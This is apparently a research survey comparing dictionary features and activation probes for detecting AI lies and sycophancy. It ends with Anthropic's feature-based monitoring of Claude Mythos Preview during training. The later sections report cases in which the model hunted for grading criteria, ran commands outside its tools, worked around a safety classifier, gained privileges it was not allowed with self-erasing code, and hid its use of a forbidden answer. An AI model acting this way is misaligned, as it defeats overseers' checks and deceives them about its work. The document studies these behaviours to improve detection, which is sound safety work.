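A monitor only has to recognise lies or flattery, so a feature that has no effect when clamped could still be a good detector. But a developer can also build a detector without a dictionary by training a linear probe on the raw activations.

### Three ways to compute a score

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the model's activations at some token of its answer. The table gives three ways to turn them into a suspicion score.

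| Detector | Score | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| One labelled feature | $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ | A dictionary with labels |
| Classifier on many features | $\sum_{i \in S} v_i\, f_i(\mathbf{x}) + c$ | A dictionary, plus labelled lies and honest answers |
| Linear probe | $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b$ | Labelled lies and honest answers |

Here $S$ is a set of selected features, and training chooses the weights $v_i$ and $\mathbf{w}$ and the offsets $c$ and $b$.

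A detector that uses a single feature depends heavily on that feature's label. In the Among Us games, Llama features related to honesty had AUROCs from 0.182 to 0.967. A classifier would have made the 0.182 feature useful by giving it a negative weight. But learning that weight requires labelled lies, and one of the main attractions of a dictionary is that it can be used without them.

### Why features can't add information

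The encoder computes every feature from $\mathbf{x}$. Any classifier that uses the features is therefore also a classifier of $\mathbf{x}$, with the encoder as its first step. In information theory, this is an instance of the data-processing inequality:

$$I\big(Y; \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\big) \le I(Y; \mathbf{x})$$

Here $Y$ is whether the answer is a lie, $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ is the full list of feature activations, and $I$ is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The best possible detector on the features can't beat the best possible detector on the activations $\mathbf{x}$.

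It can easily do worse. Writing the activations as the reconstruction plus its error, $\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{e}$, splits a linear probe's score into parts:

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b = (b + \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}) + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i) + \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{e}$$

The sum is a classifier on the features, with weight $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$ on feature $i$. The last term comes from the part of the activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. For example, a dictionary might have only two features, with directions $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$, and encoder weights equal to those directions. If lying moved the activations only along $(0, 0.8, -0.6)$, neither feature would change, but a linear probe along that direction would catch every lie.

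However, a feature classifier can sometimes beat a linear probe, because the best detector on the activations may be nonlinear. Suppose the activation is a single number $x$ that is 0 for honest answers and either −2 or 2, equally often, for lies. A linear probe ranks one kind of lie above the honest answers and the other kind below them, so its AUROC is 0.5. The features $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x - 1)$ each fire on one kind of lie, and their sum separates lies from honest answers perfectly.

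### Why they might still generalise better or worse

A detector also has to work on lies unlike the ones in its training data. With 500 labelled answers and 4,096 numbers per token, a linear probe can nearly always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. A classifier limited to 16 features is much less able to fit chance patterns, so it should work better in new situations if those features represent the right concepts. In the harmful-intent tests on Gemma, such a classifier did worse than a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, perhaps because the dictionary lacked some of the right concepts.

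In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested the optimistic version of this argument using principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, rather than dictionary features. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's answers in role-play scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on an insider trader's reports and 0.606 on sandbagging.

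A language model then read the texts at both extremes of each of the top 100 components and rated how well the contrast would carry over to other settings. A probe trained on the 19 best-rated components scored 0.881 on the trading reports and 0.662 on sandbagging. The ratings used no test data. A search using labelled test examples found small sets of components that scored 0.929 and 0.832, so the ratings recovered much of the possible gain on the trading reports and a quarter of it on sandbagging. The components that the original probe had weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations.

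This result is encouraging for readable directions in general, because the ratings relied on the same kind of evidence as most feature labels. However, it comes from one model and one training set.

### A test on 113 datasets

The broadest comparison with real dictionary features is less encouraging. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence implies another, or whether an address is in Manhattan. They mainly used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

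They wanted to know what feature classifiers would add to existing methods. Their baseline toolkit held five methods that read the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each task, they chose the method with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They then added feature classifiers to the toolkit and repeated the process. This "quiver of arrows" approach, as they call it, guards against the common mistake of trying many dictionaries and reporting whichever did best on the test data.

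With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the process chose a feature classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score went down slightly. The researchers had expected little benefit under such easy conditions, so they made the tasks harder:

- They cut the training data to as few as two examples.
- They made one class as rare as 5% of the data.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
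- They changed the test texts on eight tasks, for example by translating them or swapping historical figures for cartoon characters.

Features gave no appreciable improvement on average in any of these conditions. They often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations when the texts were changed, even though a few meaningful features should have helped most there.

To find out why, the team had OpenAI's o1 model read the labels of the top eight features for three of the changed tasks and rank them by relevance. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, the eight features included one for mentions of living rooms and one for objects in scientific experiments. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC on the changed texts by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another. On the third task, recognising politicians, the team concluded that the classifier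 needed all eight features. Reading labels therefore helped to remove some accidental features, but the gains were smaller than those Yoo and Skapars got with components.

These tasks have clear right answers, and most of the tests use only the last token. Results might differ for deception, because its labels are less reliable and a good training set is harder to build.

### Liars' Bench

Researchers have tested many lie detectors on only one narrow kind of lie, such as false statements about geography. Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench in 2025 to cover more kinds. It has seven settings and uses lies from four open-weight models: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral Small 3.1 24B and Gemma 3 27B. The lies differ in the model's reason for lying and in whether the relevant belief is about the world, the conversation or the model itself.

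*Beyond Liars' Bench*, which Moustafa, Feser and Mai published in July 2026, uses four of the seven settings:

| Setting | What counts as a lie |
|---|---|
| Convincing game | The prompt tells the model to convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. |
| Gender secret | A model fine-tuned to assume the user's gender, and to keep this secret, denies knowing it. |
| Harm-pressure choice | In a harmful context, the model picks a wrong answer to a question about hazardous knowledge that it otherwise answers correctly. |
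| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The model says that it doesn't know how to do something hazardous, although it does. |

The training and test data came from different sources. For training, the team sampled 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of about 65,000 fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and added them to data like that used to train detectors for the original benchmark. The experiment therefore tests whether a detector trained on some lies can recognise others.

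The team compared seven probes:

- *Logistic regression* is the standard linear probe.
- *Mass-mean* uses the difference between the average lie and the average honest answer as its direction.
- *Truth2D* reduces the activations to a plane, with one direction for truth and one for whether a statement is affirmative or negated.
- *INLP* repeatedly trains a linear classifier and removes the direction it found, to see how much of the signal survives.
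- *Truncated polynomial* also uses products of pairs of activations.
- *Follow-up* asks the model, "Was your last response deceptive?", fills in the answer "No" and reads the activations there.
- *Upper bound* reads the same activations as the follow-up probe, but the team trained it on half of the very setting it was testing, then scored it on the other half.

They ran each probe on layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B, once on the raw activations and once on the 131,072 features of a Gemma Scope dictionary. The table gives the AUROCs for raw activations first and features second.

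| Setting | Logistic regression | Mass-mean | Truth2D | INLP | Truncated polynomial | Follow-up | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.53 / 0.63 | 0.66 / 0.65 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.48 / 0.46 | 0.92 / 0.92 |
| Gender secret | 0.51 / 0.46 | 0.44 / 0.45 | 0.46 / 0.44 | 0.50 / 0.45 | 0.48 / 0.43 | 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.77 / 0.78 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.48 / 0.49 | 0.48 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.47 | 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
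| Harm-pressure report | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.38 / 0.34 | 0.36 / 0.30 | 0.54 / 0.48 | 0.43 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.76 |

*Beyond Liars' Bench* concludes that the dictionary preserves the signal of deception without making it clearer. The upper-bound column supports this, since a probe with the right training examples did almost equally well on features and raw activations. The other six columns are weaker evidence. Their probes average 0.50 on raw activations and 0.49 on features across the four settings, and two detectors that both perform at chance will get similar scores.

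The paper describes the harm-pressure settings as the main exception, where features improved some individual scores. On the multiple-choice questions, features raised the AUROC of two probes by 0.01. On the knowledge reports, every probe did worse with features. The polynomial probe caught more of the lies at its default threshold (36%, up from 20%), but its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.48, so it was probably just flagging more answers, both honest and dishonest.

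Two details of the set-up make the comparison harder to interpret. Gemma Scope covers only layers 10, 22 and 34 of the 27-billion-parameter model, so the team may have applied a dictionary for one layer to activations from another, which would put features at a disadvantage. Gemma 2 27B also isn't one of the benchmark's four models, so it was probably processing lies told by other models. If so, a feature or direction for its own lies would not be expected to respond.

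Some of the labels are doubtful too. Cooney and colleagues used a model without the usual safety training to check Llama 3.3 70B's answers in the harm-pressure choice setting. The checking model's answers differed from the official correct answer for 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. If many of the supposed lies are correct answers, even a perfect lie detector would score badly, which may partly explain why the upper bound in this setting is only 0.61.

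### Detectors that get it backwards

The lowest scores in the study come from probes on raw activations in a separate test on Mistral Small 3.1 24B. On the harm-pressure knowledge reports, the transferred logistic regression probe had an AUROC of 0.14 at an early layer and 0.13 at a deeper one. The upper-bound probe scored 0.94 and 0.95 at the same layers. The activations therefore contained nearly all the information needed to identify the lies, but the transferred probe usually scored honest reports as more deceptive than lies. The original benchmark reported a similar AUROC, 0.12, for a probe on Llama 3.3 70B.

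The authors infer that the model represents a false denial of dangerous knowledge in the opposite way to an ordinary fabrication. A simpler possibility is that the probe scores cautious answers as honest. In this setting, the lie is something like "I don't know how to do that", which sounds cautious, while the honest answer admits to knowing how to do something hazardous. Such a probe would get nearly every case backwards without tracking lies.

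Depth can also reverse a result. On the harm-pressure choices, Mistral's logistic probe scored 0.64 at the early layer and 0.31 at the deeper one, but in the convincing game its score rose from 0.76 to 0.84. Neither layer was therefore better for every kind of lie. Training on more kinds of lies didn't solve this problem. Training on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations together wasn't the best option in any setting, and training on omissions alone gave the best results on the knowledge reports at both depths.

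### Detecting sycophancy

Sycophancy detectors score much higher, mostly on examples that researchers produced by asking a model to be sycophantic. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on features from several layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using each feature's highest and average activation over a whole conversation. On the 2B model, the classifier reached an accuracy of 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.955). A probe on raw activations reached 1.00, which the team treats as a ceiling.

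These figures are accuracies, not AUROCs. Elsewhere the paper reports about 80% for features and 60% for raw activations, which reverses the ranking, and it doesn't explain the discrepancy. Its results therefore don't show which detector is better.

The ceiling of 100% is probably also weak evidence about sycophancy. In the published example, the ordinary prompt is a question about which movement the German group Die Brücke belonged to. The sycophantic version adds that an expert panel has unanimously chosen the Impressionists and that the user has to go along with the panel. Since the classifier's input includes the prompt, it could get every case right by detecting the user's pressure, whether or not the model gave in.

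O'Brien and colleagues preferred features anyway, because a few had much larger weights than the rest and could be traced to particular neurons. They then fine-tuned only the roughly 3% of neurons selected using the classifier. The 2B model's preference for sycophantic answers fell from 90% to 50% on philosophy questions but rose from 50% to 80% on political questions. Choosing the neurons with a raw-activation probe gave similar rates of 54% on philosophy and 86% on politics.

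Bohacek and colleagues also report high scores for features. They classified Llama 3.1 8B's answers as sycophantic, neutral or rejecting, using only features whose activation changed steadily as the model rewrote its answers. The table gives accuracies on the dataset used for training and on three sets of unfamiliar scenarios.

| Detector | Familiar | Non-US policy | Office | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
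| Filtered features, support vector machine | 98.3% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Filtered features, logistic regression | 96.7% | 96.7% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Unfiltered features, support vector machine | 90.0% | 88.3% | 93.3% | 91.7% |
| Unfiltered features, logistic regression | 98.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge, with examples | 54.8% | 64.0% | 63.9% | 86.8% |

The table mainly compares filtered features, unfiltered features and a language model that reads the text. None of these detectors is a probe on raw activations, so the table doesn't show that a dictionary helps. The researchers did train such probes, but to check whether the signal was specific to layer 19. Across 11 layers, logistic regression on the raw activations had a cross-validated accuracy of 94.5% to 97.3%, with 95.2% at layer 19. Filtered features with the same kind of classifier scored 96.7%. The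 two were tested on different data, and the raw probe's accuracy at layer 19 varied by about 4 percentage points between folds, so there is no clear difference.

The filter itself may be useful. It improved accuracy on every dataset with support vector machines, but with logistic regression it improved accuracy only on policy and culture and slightly reduced it on the other two datasets.

The labelling partly explains the language model's poor scores. An answer counted as neutral if the prompt had asked for neutrality, but a separate judge gave those answers an average sycophancy score of 6 on a scale from −10 to 10. With equal numbers of each class, a judge that labelled every neutral answer sycophantic and got everything else right would score 67%.

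The task was also easy, because the most sycophantic rewrites contain phrases like "Dearest All-Powerful Visionary". Even a raw probe at layer 5 was right 95.3% of the time, and early layers mostly reflect the words themselves. In subtler tests, the choice of layer seems to matter more. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that linear probes on Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 are most accurate in the middle layers.

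### From Apollo's probes to FIBS

Probes on raw activations, often called dense probes, improved considerably while these comparisons were appearing. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, produced an influential early version in 2025. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues there trained a linear probe on factual statements that followed a prompt to be honest or deceptive. They scored each new answer by averaging the probe's scores over its tokens. They reported that the probe detected at least 96% of deceptive answers at a threshold meant to flag only 1% of honest ones.

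Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe but could match that figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across all honest answers, although the probe judges each answer by its average score. Pooling gives long answers more weight, so short honest answers with high averages could exceed the threshold too often. When they set the threshold using whole answers, the probe caught fewer of the deceptive role-play answers, 73.2%.

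The error would not have changed the AUROC. Thresholds also caused problems with models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie. The median AUROC for this type of probe was 0.75, so it ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.52. The team had trained a new probe for each model and set its threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. That threshold was probably a poor fit for questions about hidden behaviour. Choosing a threshold is as much a problem for features as for probes, and a good AUROC for either does not show that it will work well at the threshold chosen.

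In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues showed how much it could help to improve the training data. Their FIBS dataset contains 163,016 conversations in 28 families, and half of the conversations include a statement that contradicts something established earlier. The team made most of them by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply to existing conversations. Based on a sample of labels that Claude Fable 5 checked, the team estimates that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

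The team tested the probes on AI agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden one that the user hadn't asked for. After each action, the program appended the question, "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for the answer "No" with its score for "Yes". On SHADE-Arena, a set of such scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model that monitored the agent's actions as text. The probes also took far less compute to run. Their performance was still improving when the team trained them on the full training set, which suggests that the 1,000 DolusChat examples in *Beyond Liars' Bench* may have been too few.

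The strongest of these probes are often no longer linear. The team tried four designs, each reading six layers:

- One averages the scores of ordinary linear probes.
- One does the same with small neural networks.
- One uses the averages and covariances of activations across tokens.
- One is a small transformer that reads across tokens and layers.

On the largest Qwen3.5 model, the AUROCs of all four probe designs were within 0.05 of each other. But with thresholds that flagged 1% of innocent steps, the covariance probe caught 73.0% of the steps after the hidden task began, the transformer probe 50.3% and the small neural networks 21.8%. Linear probes were competitive on some models, and on Nemotron-3 Ultra they caught more of these steps than any other design at the same false positive rate. On Kimi K3, however, their AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.98 for the covariance and transformer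 probes.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that nobody could identify from the text alone. They asked each of eight specially trained models whether it had a particular hidden goal, so the same denial was a lie for one goal and true for another. Seven of the models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had performed poorly on them. For five of the eight, the transformer probe separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. For a model trained to underperform in mathematics, its AUROC was only 0.63, possibly because that model didn't know about its goal when asked.

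A much simpler method did about as well in this test, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the transformer probe. It used the probabilities that the model gave to admitting or denying a falsehood in reply to the follow-up question. Some of the probe's success may therefore come from asking a good question at the right moment. The team also kept only lies that were visible in the model's written reasoning, which could have made them easier to detect.

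Nobody has tested dictionary features on the FIBS data. Existing comparisons mostly use simple probes trained on little or poorly matched data, and features rarely did better than even these. Better training examples might help dictionaries too, but a classifier on features would have to improve a great deal to match the new probes.

### What features still offer

Features have a practical advantage over probes when no examples of the behaviour are available. A developer can search an existing dictionary for "deception" or "flattery" and find a candidate detector within minutes, whereas training a probe requires collecting and labelling data first. This is especially attractive for detecting lies, because labels for lying are hard to trust. The advantage is mostly limited to finding a candidate, since testing it and choosing a threshold require labelled examples. Choosing a threshold takes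 far fewer examples than training a probe.

Features can also help explain an alarm. A linear probe returns a single number, so a reviewer must still work out whether a high score reflects a lie or a discussion of lying. A feature classifier's score is a sum of contributions $v_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$, each from a labeled feature, so the reviewer could see, for example, that most of the score came from a feature for detective stories, and dismiss the alarm.

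The developer can keep the linear probe, which is the better detector, and use the dictionary to help explain what it flags, because the formula splits the probe's score into feature contributions and reconstruction error. Suppose the part of the score that varies between answers is 5. If a flattery feature contributes 3, a feature for addressing the user contributes 1 and the reconstruction error contributes 1, then the dictionary accounts for four fifths of it. A large error term would mean that the explanation is incomplete. The formula works directly only for linear probes, so it wouldn't explain the covariance and transformer probes in the same way.

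Such explanations depend on the accuracy of the feature labels. One of the sycophancy features that Bohacek and colleagues found in Llama originally had a label about Spanish feminine articles, which would have been little help to a reviewer trying to understand a sycophancy alarm.

The strongest case for features is that they can reveal something nobody was looking for, such as the inner-conflict feature in Claude's forgotten-word test or OpenAI's "provocative" feature. Simpler methods can find some of these things too. Kantamneni and colleagues first used features to find accidental patterns and bad labels in their datasets, then got similar results from raw activations. But their datasets already had labels, which gave the simpler methods a starting point. An auditor with a new model and no particular suspicion has none. If a dictionary reveals a behaviour worth watching for, the auditor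 can collect examples of it and train a probe.

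## Monitoring Claude models with concealment and manipulation features

Reinforcement learning produces far more transcripts than people can read, and if cheating earns rewards in some of them, the model will cheat more. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used dictionary features to select transcripts for closer review. It had not applied the method at this scale before.

### From a list of concepts to a human reviewer

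Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, using a version from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The monitoring had six steps:

1. Anthropic listed concepts of interest, including reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, awareness of being evaluated, and distress.
2. An automated pipeline built contrast pairs for each concept and used them to find matching features. The researchers added other features that had stood out when they investigated individual transcripts.
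3. From time to time they sampled transcripts from post-training and recorded each feature's highest activation anywhere in the transcript.
4. They flagged a transcript if that maximum fell in the 99th percentile of a calibration set, a reference collection that shows how strongly the feature normally fires.
5. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The pipeline then dropped clusters where the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, for example because the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
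6. The researchers filtered the remaining clusters for notable or concerning behaviour and read the most concerning ones themselves.

Using a feature's maximum activation makes sense for an AI agent, because one bad action may take up only a few dozen tokens in a very long session. But longer transcripts are also more likely to cross the threshold by chance. If a feature exceeds it by chance on one token in a million, it will flag about 1% of transcripts with 10,000 tokens and 9.5% of those with 100,000.

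Anthropic sometimes used training to fix problems the pipeline had exposed, but it never used feature activations as a direct training signal. Penalising the model whenever a deception feature fired might have taught it to deceive without activating that feature, in which case the monitor would have missed the deception.

### How many flags could be real

A percentile threshold fixes the number of alarms in advance. If the sampled transcripts resemble the calibration set, each feature flags about 1% of them, however much or little misbehaviour they contain. Let $\pi$ be the share of transcripts that contain the behaviour. Even a perfect feature is then subject to two limits:

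$$\text{share of flags that are real} \le \min\!\left(1, \frac{\pi}{0.01}\right), \qquad \text{share of real cases flagged} \le \min\!\left(1, \frac{0.01}{\pi}\right)$$

The table applies these limits to an invented sample of 100,000 transcripts, in which one feature raises 1,000 flags.

| How common the behaviour is | Real cases | Flags that are real, at best | Real cases missed, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
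| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 10 (1%) | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 100 (10%) | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 (100%) | 0 |
| 1 in 20 | 5,000 | 1,000 (100%) | 4,000 |

For rare behaviour, at least 99% of the flags in the first row are false alarms, but the feature could still save reviewers a great deal of work. If it catches nine of the ten real cases, a reviewer who reads the 1,000 flagged transcripts will find nine, which is 90 times the average of 0.1 they would find in 1,000 random transcripts.

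The bottom row shows the opposite problem, where a habit that already appears in 5% of transcripts would exceed the 1% quota and most cases would go unflagged. But if the calibration set came from an earlier stage of training with less misbehaviour, the share of flagged transcripts could rise above 1%, which would be a useful warning.

Anthropic also monitored several features at once, which raises the number of flags. If 50 features each fired independently on 1% of transcripts, the share of transcripts with at least one flag would be $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. Related features tend to fire on the same transcripts, so the real share would be lower. Anthropic's description of the pipeline doesn't include how many features were monitored, how many flags they raised or how many flags remained after each step.

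### Separating the subject from the act

The fifth step separates deception as a subject from deception by the model, using Claude's reading of the transcript rather than the dictionary. If a deception feature fires because the model is summarising a court case about fraud, Claude can read the transcript, see that the fraud is the defendant's, and group it with similar summaries for removal. A feature that responds only to the subject of deception can therefore be good enough for the first pass, as long as misbehaving models also tend to activate it.

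Because a text reader now makes the final judgement, the pipeline is likely to miss misbehaviour that the text doesn't reveal. Agent transcripts help because they usually contain the commands the model ran and their output. If a model writes that all tests passed but the log above shows three failures, the reader can see the lie. In a conversation with no such record, a well-made lie might look like an ordinary answer, and the reader would dismiss the correct flag along with the false alarms.

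Removing whole clusters is also riskier than removing single transcripts. A session where the model reads about fraud and then falsifies its own summary could easily end up in a cluster with 200 sessions where it only read about fraud.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model, Anthropic tested whether Claude judges other Claude models leniently. It asked Claude models to grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour and told them that either Claude or another company's model had produced the transcript. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient towards Claude, but only by about 0.1 points out of 10. A bias that small probably matters much less than losing a rare case in a large cluster.

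### Three transcripts that the features flagged

Anthropic describes three episodes out of many that the pipeline surfaced.

In the first case, the model searched the file system for information about how its work would be scored, and eventually found the grading criteria. A "strategic manipulation" feature fired during the search. The model wasn't manipulating anyone at that point, so the label fits badly, but the flag was useful because a developer would want to know that a model is looking for the grading criteria.

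In the second case, the model had a task to do in a web browser. It decided its tools weren't sufficient and found a way to run commands outside them. Features for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" fired while it considered and carried out the plan. The "security bypass" label describes the act quite well here.

In the third and oddest case, the task involved deleting files, but a bug in the training set-up left the model without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired as the model considered this. Anthropic accepts that the solution was valid but still worries that, if the model represents the missing tool as an implied restriction and ignoring that restriction as wrong, rewarding the episode could teach it to do things it regards as wrong. Emergent misalignment makes this concern more plausible,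 since the apparent intent behind the training examples seemed to matter there too.

But the argument depends heavily on the guilt label being accurate. The feature might also fire when someone apologises for a makeshift solution, or when a text describes destroying something. Anthropic could test this by repeating the task with an explicit statement that emptying the files is fine. If the feature still fired, it would be a poor guide to whether the model thought it was breaking a rule.

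### A second reading of the same activations

For its longer case studies, Anthropic compared the features with a tool called an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to turn the activations at one token into a description in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how the training works. The verbalizer $V$ writes a description of the activations $\mathbf{x}$, and a second model, the reconstructor $R$, tries to rebuild them from the description alone:

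$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = R\big(V(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models that start as copies of the model under study. Training rewards them for bringing the reconstructed activation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ close to the original $\mathbf{x}$. An NLA resembles an SAE, except that the activations pass through a piece of text instead of a short list of active features.

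A text description can express things that a single feature can't, such as who is hiding what from whom. This makes the method appealing for distinguishing deception as a topic from actual deception. However, the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable, and Anthropic warns that they can contain invented details. Anthropic trusts a concept more when it recurs across several tokens.

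The verbalizer and the features both draw on activations from the same model, so the verbalizer does not provide independent evidence. Those activations carry information about the text so far. If the model represents a program as malware, both methods may pick that up, whatever the model intends to do with the program.

Mythos Preview's search for credentials shows how features and the verbalizer can complement each other. A feature for security risks and data leaks fired when the model began inspecting a protected process, and it grew stronger as the model continued. The verbalizer described the attempt as risky and a long shot. Other features fired for persisting after failure, trying a fallback and finding something valuable. Anthropic speculates that the drive to finish the task outweighed the model's assessment of the risk. It doesn't claim that the model knew it was doing wrong, because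 both methods indicated only an awareness that the actions might be unsafe or cross a boundary.

### When secrecy features fired on a workaround that seemed legitimate

In another coding session, a safety classifier stopped the model from putting a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, then immediately planned a way to get the same result without the setting appearing in the script. A "policy violation" feature fired both when the model first tried to include the setting and when it acknowledged the block.

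As the model wrote this plan, features for evasion and bypassing fired, along with a group of features for secrecy and another for policy violations. The text didn't mention concealment, evasion or policy, so something in the situation activated these features, not the vocabulary. This is better evidence than most of the published examples for Claude 3 Sonnet, where the passages that activated the secrecy feature were openly about secrets.

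The verbalizer's descriptions suggest that the model did not think it was being sneaky. When the classifier first blocked the model, they presented the request as legitimate work and leaving the setting to the user as "the right call". Anthropic interprets the features as tracking that the model was getting round a check, without implying that it thought this was wrong.

The interpretation is reasonable, and the details of the episode mostly support it. The model wrote in a comment that the user should add the setting later, so it wasn't hiding the plan from the user. If the plan was meant to mislead anyone, it was the classifier. Secrecy also isn't necessarily dishonest, as an anonymous donation shows.

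But the evidence leaves room for other explanations. The reported descriptions come from the moment of the block, whereas the secrecy features fired later, while the model was writing the plan. The model's representation of the plan could have changed in between. The verbalizer might also have picked up a rationalization, since a model can represent an action as legitimate even when it isn't. Scripts that deal with permissions may also activate secrecy features even when nobody has forbidden anything. Running the same task without the classifier would help to test this. If the features fired just as strongly, they would be responding to the type of code the model was writing.

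For monitoring, the flag was justified under any of these explanations, because the model had agreed with a safety check and then tried to defeat its purpose. The secrecy features couldn't show the motive, so reading them as proof of deceptive intent would have gone beyond the evidence. The attempt failed because the classifier caught the workaround too, and the model then wrote a clean script.

### Two cover-ups

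Anthropic found a few rare cases in which the model seemed to hide what it had done, and examined two of them. Both came from internal coding sessions with earlier versions of Mythos Preview.

In one case, the model needed to edit files it didn't have permission to change. After a long search, it found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, and called the approach "sneaky". Features for backdoors, vulnerabilities and malware were active while it made the plan. The verbalizer's descriptions contained a lot of excitement about the discovery and some hints that the code was malicious.

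The model also designed the code to disable itself after running. It explained in a comment that this would keep later comparisons between files clean, a reason Anthropic calls technically plausible. But features for strategic manipulation fired during the clean-up, and the verbalizer labelled the step a "cleanup to avoid detection". A feature for concealed or deceptive actions had fired on the line that activated the exploit.

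Reading activations is useful in a case like this, where the model's stated reason was innocent but its activations suggested concealment. It is unclear how much the activations prove, though. Malware often removes its own traces, so code that gains extra privileges and then erases itself looks like malware regardless of who wrote it or why. A model that recognised this pattern could activate concealment features even if it really did want clean file comparisons.

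In the other cover-up, the model came across the answer to its task in database records that Anthropic had told it not to read. The answer appeared in the results of an overly broad search that the model wrote while fixing an unrelated problem. The model submitted that number without saying where it came from. It also widened the answer's margin of error to avoid suspicion, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

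| Moment | Features | Verbalizer |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the search | None of concern | No description reported |
| The answer appears | Cheating, having privileged information, and a "point of no return" | The model can't undo what it has seen and should be pragmatic |
| The model reasons that it didn't mean to do this | Rationalising theft, and "just following orders" | A push towards self-justification |
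| The model chooses the margin of error | Avoiding suspicion, and strategic manipulation | It must avoid looking as if it knew the answer |

The session's topic stayed the same throughout, but the feature activations changed when the model's situation did, which makes it less likely that the features were responding only to the topic. Anthropic takes their inactivity at the first step as a sign that the search was an accident. That seems fair, although an inactive feature is always weak evidence of innocence.

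Anthropic's reading of the third step is more doubtful. It thinks the features there suggest that the model regarded its own explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. But by Anthropic's account of the first step, the explanation was true of the search, even if not of the decision to use the answer, and a feature for excuses might well also activate on honest ones.

The features also weren't needed to catch this cover-up, because the model had written in its reasoning that it intended to look plausible. They would have been more valuable if the model had widened the margin without writing anything about it.

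### Selected cases without error rates

The flagged episodes show, as Anthropic claims, that reading activations can be useful for monitoring, but they are chosen examples and can't be used to judge how well the method works. Anthropic's description of the pipeline omits how often flags were false alarms and how much misbehaviour went unflagged. To estimate how much was missed, the researchers would have to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts or plant known cases of misbehaviour.

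The examples may also be unrepresentative of the model that Anthropic released, because all the white-box analyses used early versions. Anthropic believes that overly aggressive actions became much less frequent and severe, and it has not seen the cover-up behaviour in the final version.

The system card does include figures for a related problem, whether the model secretly thinks it is being tested. In staged audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed some awareness of this, mostly unspoken and visible only in the verbalizer's descriptions. In 465 ordinary coding sessions, only seven of about 2,700 turns did. The contrast is reassuring because a verbalizer that reported test awareness indiscriminately would have reported it often in both settings. But a probe built from contrasting prompts was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. Two ways of reading the same activations can therefore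 disagree quite often, and case studies where they agree may make them seem more reliable than they are.

Finding the cause of a flagged behaviour was harder. Anthropic cut off transcripts just before a misaligned action and had both the final model and the model before post-training continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and acted overeagerly more often, but it was modestly less likely to deceive or conceal. The researchers struggled to trace these changes to particular features. In some cases, searching the text of the training data for telling phrases or commands worked better, because it found examples that had directly reinforced the behaviour.

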